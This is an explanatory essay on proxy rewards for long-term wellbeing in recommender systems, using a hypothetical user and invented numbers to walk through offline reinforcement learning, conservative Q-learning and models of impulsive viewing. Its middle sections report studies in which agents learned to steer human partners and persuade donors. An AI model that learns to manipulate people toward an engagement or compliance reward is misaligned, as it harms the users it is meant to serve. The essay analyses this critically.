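# Proxy rewards for long-term wellbeing in systems that learn from user logs to steer behaviour

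## The problem: what people value is not in the log

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show a person next, such as a video, a song or a product. Most large recommenders learn what to show from stored records of what people did before, and some health apps and chatbots learn in the same way. Engineers give the system a number to maximise, and it learns from the records which choices tend to raise that number, and so how to change what people do. The records almost never include what people value over months or years, so engineers use measurable substitutes such as clicks, minutes watched, return visits or survey answers. The system can then get better at raising the number without doing the person any more good, and sometimes it does harm.

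Dana, a hypothetical user, wants to be asleep by eleven but most nights is still watching short videos after midnight. When she opens the app at 10:40, it can show her the video she is most likely to click, followed by another, or offer a playlist that ends after four videos. Which option the app learns to show depends on the reward its engineers chose.

Sleep researchers call Dana's trouble bedtime procrastination, which means putting off going to bed when nothing external forces the delay. It affects over 60% of college students, according to *The chain mediation effect of self-regulation and pre-sleep smartphone use*. *Sleepless in Germany*, a study of a questionnaire that measures the problem, found that each extra point on the scale was associated with about 22 minutes less sleep a night. This correlation may not be causal, since people who sleep badly for other reasons may also stay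 up with their phones.

### What a log records

A log is the record of situations, system actions and user responses that the system learns from. One entry for Dana might read: Tuesday, 11:52 p.m., on her phone, sixty videos since 10:40; the app showed a clip of a dog on a skateboard; she watched 38 of its 40 seconds and tapped "like".

Real logs look much like this, at enormous scale. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) is a log from a short-video service, with over 40 billion interactions between 10 million users and almost 20 million videos within six months. A log from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, holds watch time, likes and comments, and also records when a user presses "Do not recommend" or "Report". *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) reports an average of 7,417 videos per user in that log over the collection period, yet only about 29% of users gave negative feedback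 on even one video. Netflix's members generate hundreds of billions of events, and according to *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), the company learns from plays, how long they lasted, titles abandoned, and thumbs up or down.

None of these logs records what the person meant to do that evening, and there is some evidence that this matters more than how many minutes they spent. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, followed 21 people for a week and surveyed them about 1,445 social media sessions. They asked about regret, meaning the judgment in hindsight that the time would have been better spent another way. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they felt they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). With both in the same model, the coefficient for length fell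 to 0.18. Regret was also higher at night.

The sample was small and consisted mostly of undergraduates who used social media heavily. Both the gap and the regret were self-reported, so someone already annoyed with herself may have answered both questions more negatively. But a much larger study by Lukoff and colleagues, which Ahmed and colleagues review, points to the same conclusion. Across 86,402 sessions of app use, duration predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt.

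### How a log becomes a policy

In the standard description of the learning problem, the state, s, is the situation the system faces, which here includes Dana, the time (10:40 p.m.) and the videos she has just seen. The action, a, is what the system does, such as offering the playlist. The reward, r, is the number the designers assign to what happens next, such as 1 if she clicks and 0 if she does not. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

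Since one recommendation can affect what happens after the next one, the system may add up rewards over a sequence of steps and look for the policy with the highest expected total. The horizon, H, is how far ahead it counts. Many systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and so on for H steps. The choice of γ does a lot of quiet work. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, point to an earlier news recommender with a discount factor of 0.4 and a product recommender with 0.9. At 0.4, a reward three recommendations away counts for 6% of an immediate one. At 0.9 the system looks further ahead, but if Dana watches sixty clips in an evening and each clip is one step, whatever happens after the last of them counts for less than a five-hundredth of the next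 click. Tomorrow morning has all but dropped out of the sum.

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy for sequences of decisions from a fixed log, without trying new actions on people during training. Maystre and colleagues used it at Spotify to improve podcast recommendations from historical data. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes using it to lead people from suboptimal behaviour towards better actions, which is what we might hope an app would do for Dana.

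Counting rewards over a longer period does not by itself add information that the log lacks. If the reward is a click, six months of rewards are just six months of clicks. The target outcome is what the person values over months or years and what the system is meant to improve. The proxy reward is a measurable quantity that the system maximises in its place. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, give a simple example of a proxy reward. A member plays a recommended show, finishes it and gives it a thumbs-up, and a formula turns these actions into a score for the recommendation.

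Much of the industry literature uses "long-term" for business outcomes rather than users' wellbeing. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, whose standard problem was to predict how a change in ranking would affect the number of daily users six months later. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) objects that "long-term value" in recommender research mostly means retention or sustained engagement, and that systems built on these can worsen harms such as addiction. The underlying dispute, over whether to go by what people choose or by what makes them better off, is an old one in welfare economics. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) applies it to recommenders.

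### Three things Dana might value

"Better off" can mean several things. In its guidelines for national surveys, the OECD (2025) divides subjective well-being into affect, life evaluation and eudaimonia. Affect is how a person feels, and questions about a short period, such as the past day, measure it most accurately. Life evaluation is a considered judgment of one's life or some part of it, often given as a score for life satisfaction. Eudaimonia is the sense of living well, which includes feeling that what one does is worthwhile and that one is competent, autonomous and growing.

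The plausible targets for a system that steers behaviour are experienced mood, life satisfaction, and the goals a person endorses on reflection. These goals partly overlap with eudaimonia, since acting on one's own considered aims is part of autonomy, but someone can pursue a goal they endorse and feel neither competent nor fulfilled.

Suppose the app offers Dana the short playlist every night for three months. She is now asleep by eleven most nights, so the playlist has met her goal. The effect on her mood is less clear. The hour before bed is duller, and she sometimes lies there wishing she had something to watch, but her mornings are better. Whether her average mood has risen depends on the size of each change and on when somebody asks her. Her life satisfaction may not have changed at all. She might rate it 7 out of 10 in both December and March, because her answer mostly reflects her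 job and her family. This is plausible, since in *Sleepless in Germany* bedtime procrastination accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in life satisfaction between people.

Another difficulty with goals is that people revise them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Her new instruction would read the same whether she had changed her mind for good reasons, was having a weak moment, or wanted something different partly because of the assistant's own effect on her, which is called preference influence.

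### Habits

A habit is behaviour that a cue triggers automatically because the person has repeated it many times in the presence of that cue. *Differential influence of habit components on compulsive and problematic reward-seeking behavior* describes how an action that has brought a good result in some situation gains value and the person repeats it, until the situation alone triggers it, whether or not they still value the result. A habit can therefore outlast the person's reasons for it. Dana first watched videos in bed because they were fun. Now, when she lies down with her phone within reach, she opens the app before she has decided to.

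To test for habits in rodents, researchers train an animal to act for some outcome, then make the outcome less desirable or break its link with the action. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* summarises these studies. An animal that keeps performing the action is acting out of habit. In everyday life, the equivalent sign is behaviour that conflicts with a person's current goals. Stress can make such behaviour more likely, according to *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life*, because people tend to fall back on habits when their self-control is low.

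*Development and Validation of a Daily Habit Scale* states explicitly that frequency alone doesn't establish a habit, and frequency is most of what a log contains. A nurse who watches videos from eleven until half past twelve after a late shift, and is glad of it, could have the same log entries as Dana.

*Bad habits–good goals?* notes that researchers have found it hard to induce habits in people in the laboratory, and places any given response on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control. Dana probably watches some clips late at night because she wants to see them and others because they are next. Engineers also use the word "habit" more loosely. Maystre and colleagues use it for a pattern of returning to the same podcast or playlist. They treat this pattern as a source of lasting satisfaction, which it may well be.

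### Why not maximise the target outcome directly?

Suppose the makers of Dana's app had chosen one of the three meanings and wanted the app to learn from it. The data they needed would arrive late. Even modest delays cause trouble. Pan and colleagues describe Netflix members who watch a few minutes of a show on the first day and take weeks to finish it. If Netflix waited for them to finish before updating its policy, the policy would go out of date and do especially badly with new titles. An outcome that takes six months to appear makes this problem much worse. Companies also make most decisions faster than that. In the survey of practice by Sigerson and colleagues, typical experiments last between three days and three months.

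For most users, the app would never learn how satisfied they are with their lives. By 2023 close to 90% of OECD countries asked about life satisfaction in national household surveys, but statistical offices hold the data, which aren't linked to anyone's viewing history. The app could ask its users, but most would ignore the question. Many Netflix members don't even give a thumbs up or down after finishing a show.

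Long-term outcomes are noisy when they are finally observed, and any one recommendation has very little effect on them. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring what a single unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) describe the same difficulty at Google with a much simpler outcome, whether users come back. Those events are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation.

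To use invented numbers, suppose that life satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across people, and that one recommendation shifts Dana's score three months later by 0.001 points. To detect an effect that small, a randomised experiment with the usual settings (a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would need about 63 million people in each group. If a change to the whole policy shifted scores by 0.1 points, about 6,300 people in each group would be enough. A company could therefore find out whether a new policy helps people and still have no usable signal about which recommendations helped, even though the system has to choose between individual recommendations. Even whole-policy effects can be tiny. When Li and colleagues gave about 10% of Netflix's traffic a new ranking model for four weeks, the company's core online metric rose by 0.006%,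 though the comparison was with a system that engineers had tuned for years.

Even with perfect measurement, it is hard to tell which action caused an outcome. If Dana is sleeping well in March, the cause might be the first playlist in January, the fortieth, or something outside the app. Maystre and colleagues point out that the value of one action also depends on later ones. For example, a playlist that ends at 10:55 does little good if the app sends a notification at 11:05. In a large company, one team may run the playlists and another the notifications, each trying to raise its own short-term metric.

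Companies respond by learning from behaviour they can observe soon. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that approximates long-term value with rewards based on near-term behaviour, such as deeper engagement within a session. Five kinds of proxy reward are the main candidates.

Engagement is what users do in the product in the short run, such as clicks, likes and minutes watched. By this measure, every clip Dana finishes counts in the app's favour. Retention is whether and how often she comes back over weeks or months. A surrogate index predicts the long-run outcome from several early measurements and user characteristics, so Dana's first week with the playlist would be used to estimate how she will be doing in half a year. Self-reported satisfaction is what she says when asked about an item, a session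 or her life. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) builds a proxy from such survey answers because behavioural signals, though abundant, are often noisy and biased. A stated goal is what a person says in advance that they want to do or become, such as Dana's goal of being asleep by eleven.

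## How offline learning turns a reward into influence

The learning procedure is much the same whichever of these proxy rewards the engineers choose. The resulting policy exploits, among other things, how people change in response to what it shows them.

### Estimating what an action leads to

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose Dana's app makes one choice a week. Every night that week it offers either "clickable", the videos she is most likely to tap, or "wind-down", the playlist that ends after four videos. Her habit of watching in bed is either strong or weak. A week of clickable leaves it strong, and a week of wind-down leaves it weak. The reward is the number of nights that week she is asleep by eleven. If she starts the week with a strong habit, the reward is 1 under clickable and 3 under wind-down. If she starts with a weak habit, it is 3 under clickable and 6 under wind-down. All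 the numbers about Dana in this section are invented.

Many offline methods estimate the value of each action, written Q(s, a). This is the total reward that follows if the system takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions afterwards. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, give the standard rule, which in this simple case is

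Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is this week's reward, s′ is Dana's state next week, and "max" is the value of the best action a′ available then. With no discounting (γ = 1), the calculation can start in the last week and work backwards. In that week wind-down is the better action in both states, so a weak habit is worth 6 nights and a strong one is worth 3. One week earlier, with a strong habit, wind-down is worth 3 + 6 = 9 and clickable is worth 1 + 3 = 4. The policy then takes the action with the highest value in each state. A real recommender has far too many states for a table like this, so engineers train a neural network until the two sides of the equation are roughly equal across the log.

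The method can find a policy of ten weeks of wind-down even if no user in the log had all ten. One user with a strong habit might have had a single week of wind-down and then gone back to clickable. Another, whose habit was already weak after a fortnight's camping, might have had wind-down and slept well. The first user's week of wind-down ends in the state where the second user's begins, so the rule for Q joins them, which researchers call stitching. It depends on the two users being alike at the join. If the camper never had much of a habit, her good week is weak evidence of what Dana's second week would be like.

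### Reweighting the log

Other methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when high rewards followed it. The difficulty is that an older policy, the logging policy, chose the actions in the log. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each logged example by

(probability that the new policy takes the action) ÷ (probability that the logging policy took it)

If the old app offered wind-down in 2% of weeks and the new policy would offer it in half of them, each logged wind-down week gets a weight of 25 and each clickable week gets a weight of about 0.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how YouTube used this correction in a recommender that chose from about a million videos. Because several older systems had produced the log, YouTube did not have the logging probabilities and used part of the model to estimate them.

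The weights multiply over a sequence. A policy that always offers wind-down gives each matching week a weight of 50, so a record of ten matching weeks would get a weight of about 10¹⁷, if one existed. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2022) notes that the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Engineers therefore keep only a few of the weights. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues limit how many they multiply when they train a music recommender on logged listening sessions (*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, 2026). Their reward is 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track the user hears.

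The cap makes the estimates more stable, but it misses slow effects. If it keeps only the first week's weight, the later rewards in the estimate are those that followed under the old policy, which showed Dana wind-down once and then nearly always went back to clickable. The estimate for wind-down becomes roughly 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 and so on, when ten weeks of it would bring 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 and so on.

### The penalty on actions the log does not cover

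Value estimates work better for long sequences, but they are unreliable for actions that rarely or never appear in the log. The network still assigns these actions values, some of which are too high by chance. Taking the maximum selects these overestimates, and the rule for Q then passes the error back to earlier states. A system that could experiment would try the action and correct its estimate, but an offline system can't. Deffayet and colleagues warn that a policy with excellent predicted returns can therefore perform arbitrarily badly once deployed.

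Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of that name, adds a penalty. In its most common form it looks for the Q that minimises the following quantity, averaged over the entries in the log:

α × [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_log) ] + ½ × [ Q(s, a_log) − (r + γ max Q(s′, a′)) ]²

- The squared part is the ordinary learning error, the gap between the two sides of the rule for Q. The symbol a_log stands for the action in that log entry.
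- The sum Σ runs over every action the system could have taken, including those it never took. The logarithm of the summed exponentials comes out slightly above the largest Q, so making it smaller pushes down whichever action looks best.
- Subtracting Q(s, a_log) has the opposite effect on the logged action and pushes its value up. If the best-looking action is also the usual one in the log, the two pushes nearly cancel.
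- The number α sets how much the penalty matters relative to the learning error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives 1 to 10 as a common range for fixed values.

With the earlier values of 4 for clickable and 9 for wind-down, the first bracket averages about 4.9 if 98% of the log is clickable and about 0.1 if 98% is wind-down. The penalty for rating wind-down much higher is therefore nearly fifty times as large when the log has few examples of it.

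Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α the method will not, on average, overestimate the value of the policy it learns. They also show that it amounts to maximising reward with a penalty for departing from the logging policy. On many standard tests with simulated robots and video games, it achieved two to five times the reward of earlier methods.

### Learning to influence people in a kitchen game

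In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan used conservative Q-learning to steer human partners in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The players try to deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. For each one, they put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a plate and deliver the soup. At each step, a player can stand still, move one square or interact with whatever is in front of them.

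The logs were tiny. For the first experiment, pairs of people played 20 games of 1,200 steps under the normal rules and another 5 in which one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without the other knowing. The researchers then changed the goal. In one kitchen, soups delivered by the human partner now counted double, and in another, soups containing only tomatoes did. They recalculated the rewards in the log as if the new rules had applied all along. This relabelling takes little effort, and it means one log can be used to train policies for any purpose that somebody can score from the recorded events.

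Ten people then played alongside the trained agents, in 30 games of 400 steps for each kitchen and method. The offline agent earned more reward than agents that imitated the human players or an agent that had learned by playing in a simulator. In the kitchen where human deliveries earned a reward, the offline agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. In one game, the partner dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup.

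The researchers checked the log and found no pair who had done this. In the log, however, some players had picked up a plate by mistake and left it on a counter, and players also tended to use a plate that was lying nearby. The agent's policy combined these two behaviours.

In a second experiment, the researchers studied longer-lasting influence. A partner's next move depends on a plan the agent cannot observe, so they trained a separate network to summarise that plan from the last four states of the game. They collected 20 games in each of two new kitchens. One player knew that tomato soups counted double, while the other knew only that they lacked some information. The trained agent blocked the onions when its partner headed for them, and returned to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes. It earned more reward than an agent that had the same history but no separate summary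 of the plan.

To rule out the possibility that the agent was just better at cooking, the researchers paired each agent with a scripted partner that fetched onions whatever happened. All the methods then did about equally well, so the advantage appeared only with partners who could change. The researchers also report that when people played, rewards were much higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because no soup is ready at the start, so the first steps would probably earn less with any partner. They did not test whether anyone kept to the new strategy after the game.

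"Suboptimal" in this work means scoring low on the reward the researchers chose. A partner who fetched onions was playing the ordinary game well. If the bonus had gone to onion soup, the same method would presumably have learned to block the tomatoes. Hong, Levine and Dragan call influence "a double-edged sword" and warn that pushing people to do "better" under the wrong objective can leave them worse off. Their example is recommender systems, which they blame for wasted time on social media and for polarisation. They suggest making agents properly uncertain about what people value, but leave that to future work.

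### From kitchens to conversations

Later studies have applied the approach to persuasion. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) started from 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to give up to $2 to Save the Children. Successful persuasion was too rare in these conversations for stitching to work well. The researchers used a language model to replace weak moves with better ones and generate the donor's likely replies, which expanded the log to five times its original size. In a study with 15 people, the resulting agent raised $0.57 per conversation, compared with $0.52 for the next best agent. With a standard deviation of $0.75, the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger with simulated donors, at $0.85 compared with $0.64.

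In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) trained a small value network offline and used it to guide GPT-4's choice of its next move. Simulated donors gave an average of $0.87, compared with $0.21 in the training conversations. About half of that rise came from using a better language model, because GPT-3.5 had produced the training conversations and GPT-4 raised $0.54 without the value network. The researchers state that their work includes no mechanism for preventing harmful persuasion.

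The results are also mixed when the purpose is plainly good. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to choose among persuasion styles when urging residents to flee a wildfire, with a reward of 1 if the resident agreed. When people played the residents, the system succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations, against 42 for a language model with no special training. Averaged over the characters they played, the success rates were 79% and 74%. With simulated residents, the system did worse than the language model, at 63% against 81%.

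These systems earn their reward when the person complies. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that shares the controls with someone learning to race a drone. This coach is instead rewarded for improving how well the learner would fly alone, so it lets them make some mistakes. In a study of 33 people, lap times fell by 27.9% after 40 minutes of training, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% under two other coaching methods. The coach learned from simulated learners rather than a log. An equivalent reward for Dana's app would count the nights she gets to sleep on time without its help.

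### Five rewards for Dana

The table compares five possible rewards for Dana's app over ten weeks, starting from a strong habit. The last row is how Dana would judge each week much later, and it stands in for the target outcome. The two columns on the right add up ten weeks of the same choice, assuming for simplicity that she keeps using the app throughout.

| Weekly value (invented) | Strong habit, clickable | Strong habit, wind-down | Weak habit, clickable | Weak habit, wind-down | Ten weeks of clickable | Ten weeks of wind-down |
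|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched per night | 90 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 900 | 220 |
| Chance of return | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| Enjoyment, asked at session end | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 38 |
| Nights asleep by eleven | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 57 |
| Dana's later judgement | 0 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 25 |

When its reward is minutes, return or enjoyment, the app offers clickable in all ten weeks. A longer horizon would not change this, because a strong habit combined with clickable already gives the highest weekly value in each of those three rows. When the reward is minutes, a strong habit is valuable to the app because, under clickable, a week that begins with a strong habit brings 40 more minutes a night than a week that begins with a weak one. An app trained this way would also rebuild the habit in someone who had broken it.

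Enjoyment fails as a reward for a different reason. Wind-down scores only 2 points less than clickable, and the whole gap comes from the first week, when the app asks Dana how she liked the session and she is bored. From the second week on, she enjoys wind-down as much as she enjoyed clickable. If she had started with a weak habit, the two options would have tied. But later weeks never make up the 2 points, so the app never chooses wind-down.

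With nights asleep by eleven as the reward, the app offers wind-down from the start, because 3 nights beat 1 even in the first week. Dana's later judgement favours wind-down only if the horizon is longer than one week. An app that looks one week ahead compares −2 with 0 and offers clickable. Her habit stays strong, it faces the same comparison the following week, and after ten weeks the total is 0. Looking two weeks ahead, it finds −2 + 3 = 1 and switches, and over ten weeks the total is 25. (The section on systems that change the preferences they are scored by treats horizons formally.)

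This result depends on the numbers chosen for the example. If Dana came back with probability 0.97 when her habit was weak and the app offered wind-down, perhaps because she had come to trust it, ten weeks of wind-down would total 9.53 on the return row. That would slightly exceed clickable's 9.5, so the app would do better by helping her. Whether real users behave this way is an empirical question.

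### What an engagement-driven log leaves out

The table assumes that the app has the correct outcome for every combination of habit and action. But an app that has spent years maximising minutes will have offered clickable almost every time. Suppose it offered wind-down in a random 2% of weeks. Habits become weak only after a wind-down week, so of 100,000 logged weeks, about 2,000 begin with a weak habit, and only about 40 of those also have wind-down. All the evidence for the 6 good nights that make wind-down worthwhile comes from those 40 weeks.

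Levine and colleagues point out that if a log contains no examples of high-reward situations, it may be impossible to discover them. They set this coverage problem aside because no algorithm working from a fixed log can solve it.

Penalising actions that are rare in the log makes matters worse. In the analysis by Kumar and colleagues, a policy that always takes the same action incurs a weekly penalty of α × (1/p − 1), where p is that action's share of the log. For clickable, with p = 0.98, this is 0.02α. For wind-down, with p = 0.02, it is 49α. If the reward is Dana's own goal and α is 1, ten weeks of wind-down score 57 − 490 = −433, while ten weeks of clickable score 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. The app scores best under this penalty by mixing the two at random, offering wind-down in about 6 or 7% of weeks instead of the 2% in the log, so even with a good reward it behaves much like the app that was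 maximising minutes.

Engineers could choose a smaller α, and Kumar and colleagues show that the α their guarantee requires shrinks as data accumulate. A penalty can also depend on an action's count in the log rather than its share, as in the algorithm that *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) analyses. That helps a company with billions of records, where even a rare action may appear thousands of times. But the mix of examples still matters. In tests with simulated walking robots, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that conservative Q-learning did worse when more of the log came from random behaviour and less from expert behaviour.

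Real logs also omit what happens to people after they leave. Someone may break a late-night video habit by deleting the app, which ends her record. A system that learns from return visits treats her as a failure, and the log does not show how she sleeps afterwards. People who stay can change too. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) proves that, for a robot that assists a person, evaluation against recorded goals is exact only if people's goals do not adapt to the help. Once Dana sleeps well, she might want something else from her evenings, and a log of people who received no help would not show what that is.

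The usual tests can hide the problem. Deffayet and colleagues found 24 papers on reinforcement learning for recommending sequences of items that used some form of offline evaluation. In 22 of them, the test was whether the system could predict the next item the user had interacted with. A policy passes by resembling the old one, so a policy that led people out of a habit would score badly even if it worked. (Better ways of estimating long-run value from logs come up in the section on testing proxies.)

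The direct remedy is to collect different data. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gathered its log with an exploratory policy, partly to capture rare but valuable experiences. For Dana's app, this would mean offering wind-down to randomly chosen users for several weeks in a row and accepting fewer minutes watched during the trial. The trial would have to run that long because a single week would record only the week that Dana later rates at −2.

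## Clicks and watch time: when choices show what people value

Engagement is the usual first choice of reward because companies already have the data. It works less well the more often people click on and watch things that, on reflection, they would rather have skipped.

### The case for engagement

Every evening Dana spends in the app produces dozens of data points, each within seconds of the recommendation it concerns. This makes it much easier to work out which action caused an outcome. If she swipes away after two seconds, the clip on the screen was probably the reason. Engagement is also hard to fake, at least for a person. Anyone can claim in a survey to love documentaries, but watching one takes an hour.

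Revealed preference is economists' term for inferring that people prefer what they choose to the alternatives they passed up. The inference is often sound. If Dana looks up how to fix a dripping tap, watches one video to the end and leaves, her watch time is good evidence that the video helped. A nurse who watches videos after a late shift, and is glad she did, also benefits from an app that learns from her watch time. An engineer would have to know better than she does how she should spend her evening to overrule her.

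*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows what has to be true for time on a platform to reflect what users value. In its model, a user whose decisions are all deliberate stays only while she gets more from the platform than she would elsewhere, so longer sessions generally mean happier users. This relationship can fail when the model adds an impulsive self.

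### Two selves and a bowl of chips

In their example, a party guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fine. Like a well-meaning host, the platform in their model aims only to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

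The user sees one item after another, and four numbers describe what happens:

- b is the average benefit of an item to the deliberate self, for as long as she is still interested.
- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere. It equals 1 in the examples below.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self is still interested. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
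- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. They call this moreishness.

A session therefore has two parts. The user first watches 1/(1 − q) items, on average, that she wants to watch. She then watches another p/(1 − p) items because she is hooked. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives

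expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (b − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, the deliberate self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose that for Dana b is 3, q is 0.8 and p is 0. She watches five clips on average and gets a value of 10. Engineers test two changes, each of which doubles her watch time to an average of ten clips. One adds variety and raises q to 0.9, which increases the value she gets to 20. The other starts each clip automatically and raises p to 5/6, which reduces the value she gets to 5.

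Looking at the full distribution of session lengths would not necessarily help, because p and q affect length in exactly the same way. A feed with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5 has the same distribution as one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.75, even though the first is worth 7 to Dana and the second is worth 1.

If the engineers keep raising p from the original feed, watch time keeps growing until p reaches 10/11. Dana then watches 15 clips a session and gets a value of exactly 0. Any further increase and she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, maximising watch time always leaves the user with a value of zero. They compare this to people who announce that they are giving up social media "cold turkey", and who are often its heaviest users. (The next section asks whether return visits give an earlier warning.)

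Some moreishness can be good for people, since the clips that hook Dana may also be better. If b rises with moreishness, say as 3 + 0.8p, her value peaks at 11 when p is 0.5, slightly above the 10 she started with. But a platform that maximises watch time would raise p to about 0.93, where her value falls to zero.

### When watch time is a fair proxy

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed with the most watch time is worse for the user than the best available feed, it is either more moreish or holds her interest for longer with items of lower value. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

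So watch time works well if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. If p is never above 0.1, b is always within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed lasts five items on average, then the user loses at most about 1.3, out of a value of roughly 10, when the system maximises watch time. A library of lectures might come close to meeting these conditions, but an app that can choose among millions of short videos of every kind probably doesn't.

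The platform can't observe p, but it can look for clues by running experiments. If it inserts a break into the feed, a user who is still interested will usually carry on, while one who is merely hooked has a chance to leave, so many departures straight after a break would suggest moreish content. If automatic play raises the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than the viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. A platform can also ask people how long they meant to stay. In this model, the gap between intended and actual time, which predicted regret in the study by Ahmed and colleagues, is p/(1 − p), a direct measure of moreishness. All these methods depend on an assumption about what a break or an answer means, which can't come from the usage data alone.

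Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. Dana often opens it without deciding to, so a session that leaves her worse off might not stop her from coming back. They leave habit formation to future work.

### Enrichment and temptation

The two-selves model is about how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask which item people pick. In their model every item has an enrichment u, which is what the person really gets from it, and a temptation v, which is its immediate pull. Both can differ from person to person. The person picks whichever option has the highest choice score,

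λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ is the weight she puts on enrichment when she chooses. The options always include something outside the app.

Suppose Dana's λ is 0.3. She opens the app at half past nine, early enough to watch something and still be asleep by eleven. Her outside option is to go to sleep now. The values of u and v are invented.

| Option | Enrichment u | Temptation v | Choice score | If the app offers only this | Enrichment Dana gets |
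|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | She goes to sleep | 6 |
| Short clip | 2 | 9 | 6.9 | She watches it | 2 |
| Cookery programme | 7 | 4 | 4.9 | She watches it | 7 |
| Sleep (outside option) | 6 | 3 | 3.9 | | |

An app that learns from clicks offers the clip, and Dana ends up worse off than if it had offered nothing. An app that always offers the most enriching item picks the documentary, which she ignores. The cookery programme is the best recommendation because it is tempting enough for her to choose it over sleep and is worth more to her than sleep. One of the paper's authors similarly rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

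If the app offers all three items together, Dana picks the clip, so adding an option can hurt her. If she always chose what was best for her, an extra option would at worst waste the moment she spent looking at it.

The best recommendation also depends on the alternative. At half past eleven, sleep might be worth 9 to Dana while tempting her no more than before, which gives it a choice score of 4.8. The cookery programme still scores 0.1 higher, so she would choose it, but she would get 2 points less enrichment than from sleep. The app should offer either nothing or the documentary, which she would turn down. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a student who is putting off studying for an exam. For someone whose alternative is online gambling, they would instead recommend something fairly tempting, such as a popular science show.

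### Learning the two values from data

Clicks alone cannot separate u from v. Anwar and colleagues add ratings, on the assumption that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one. This is plausible, since rating usually involves more thought. If Dana's weight on enrichment is 0.7 when she rates, the documentary scores 6.2, the cookery programme 6.1 and the clip 4.1. An app that simply followed her ratings would offer the documentary and lose her to sleep. (The section on asking users looks at ratings more closely.)

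The two signals are more useful together. For the documentary, 0.3u + 0.7v = 3.8 and 0.7u + 0.3v = 6.2, so u = 8 and v = 2. A real platform doesn't know the weights, and a click reveals only which option scored highest, so the researchers estimate everything jointly from many users' choices and ratings. They also have to assume that the choice scores of outside options follow a normal distribution, and that the platform knows how enriching those options are on average. That average can't come from the viewing log, but a short survey might provide it.

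Once the platform has these estimates, the rule for recommending is simple. For each item it calculates

(chance she picks it) × (its enrichment) + (chance she doesn't) × (average enrichment of her outside options)

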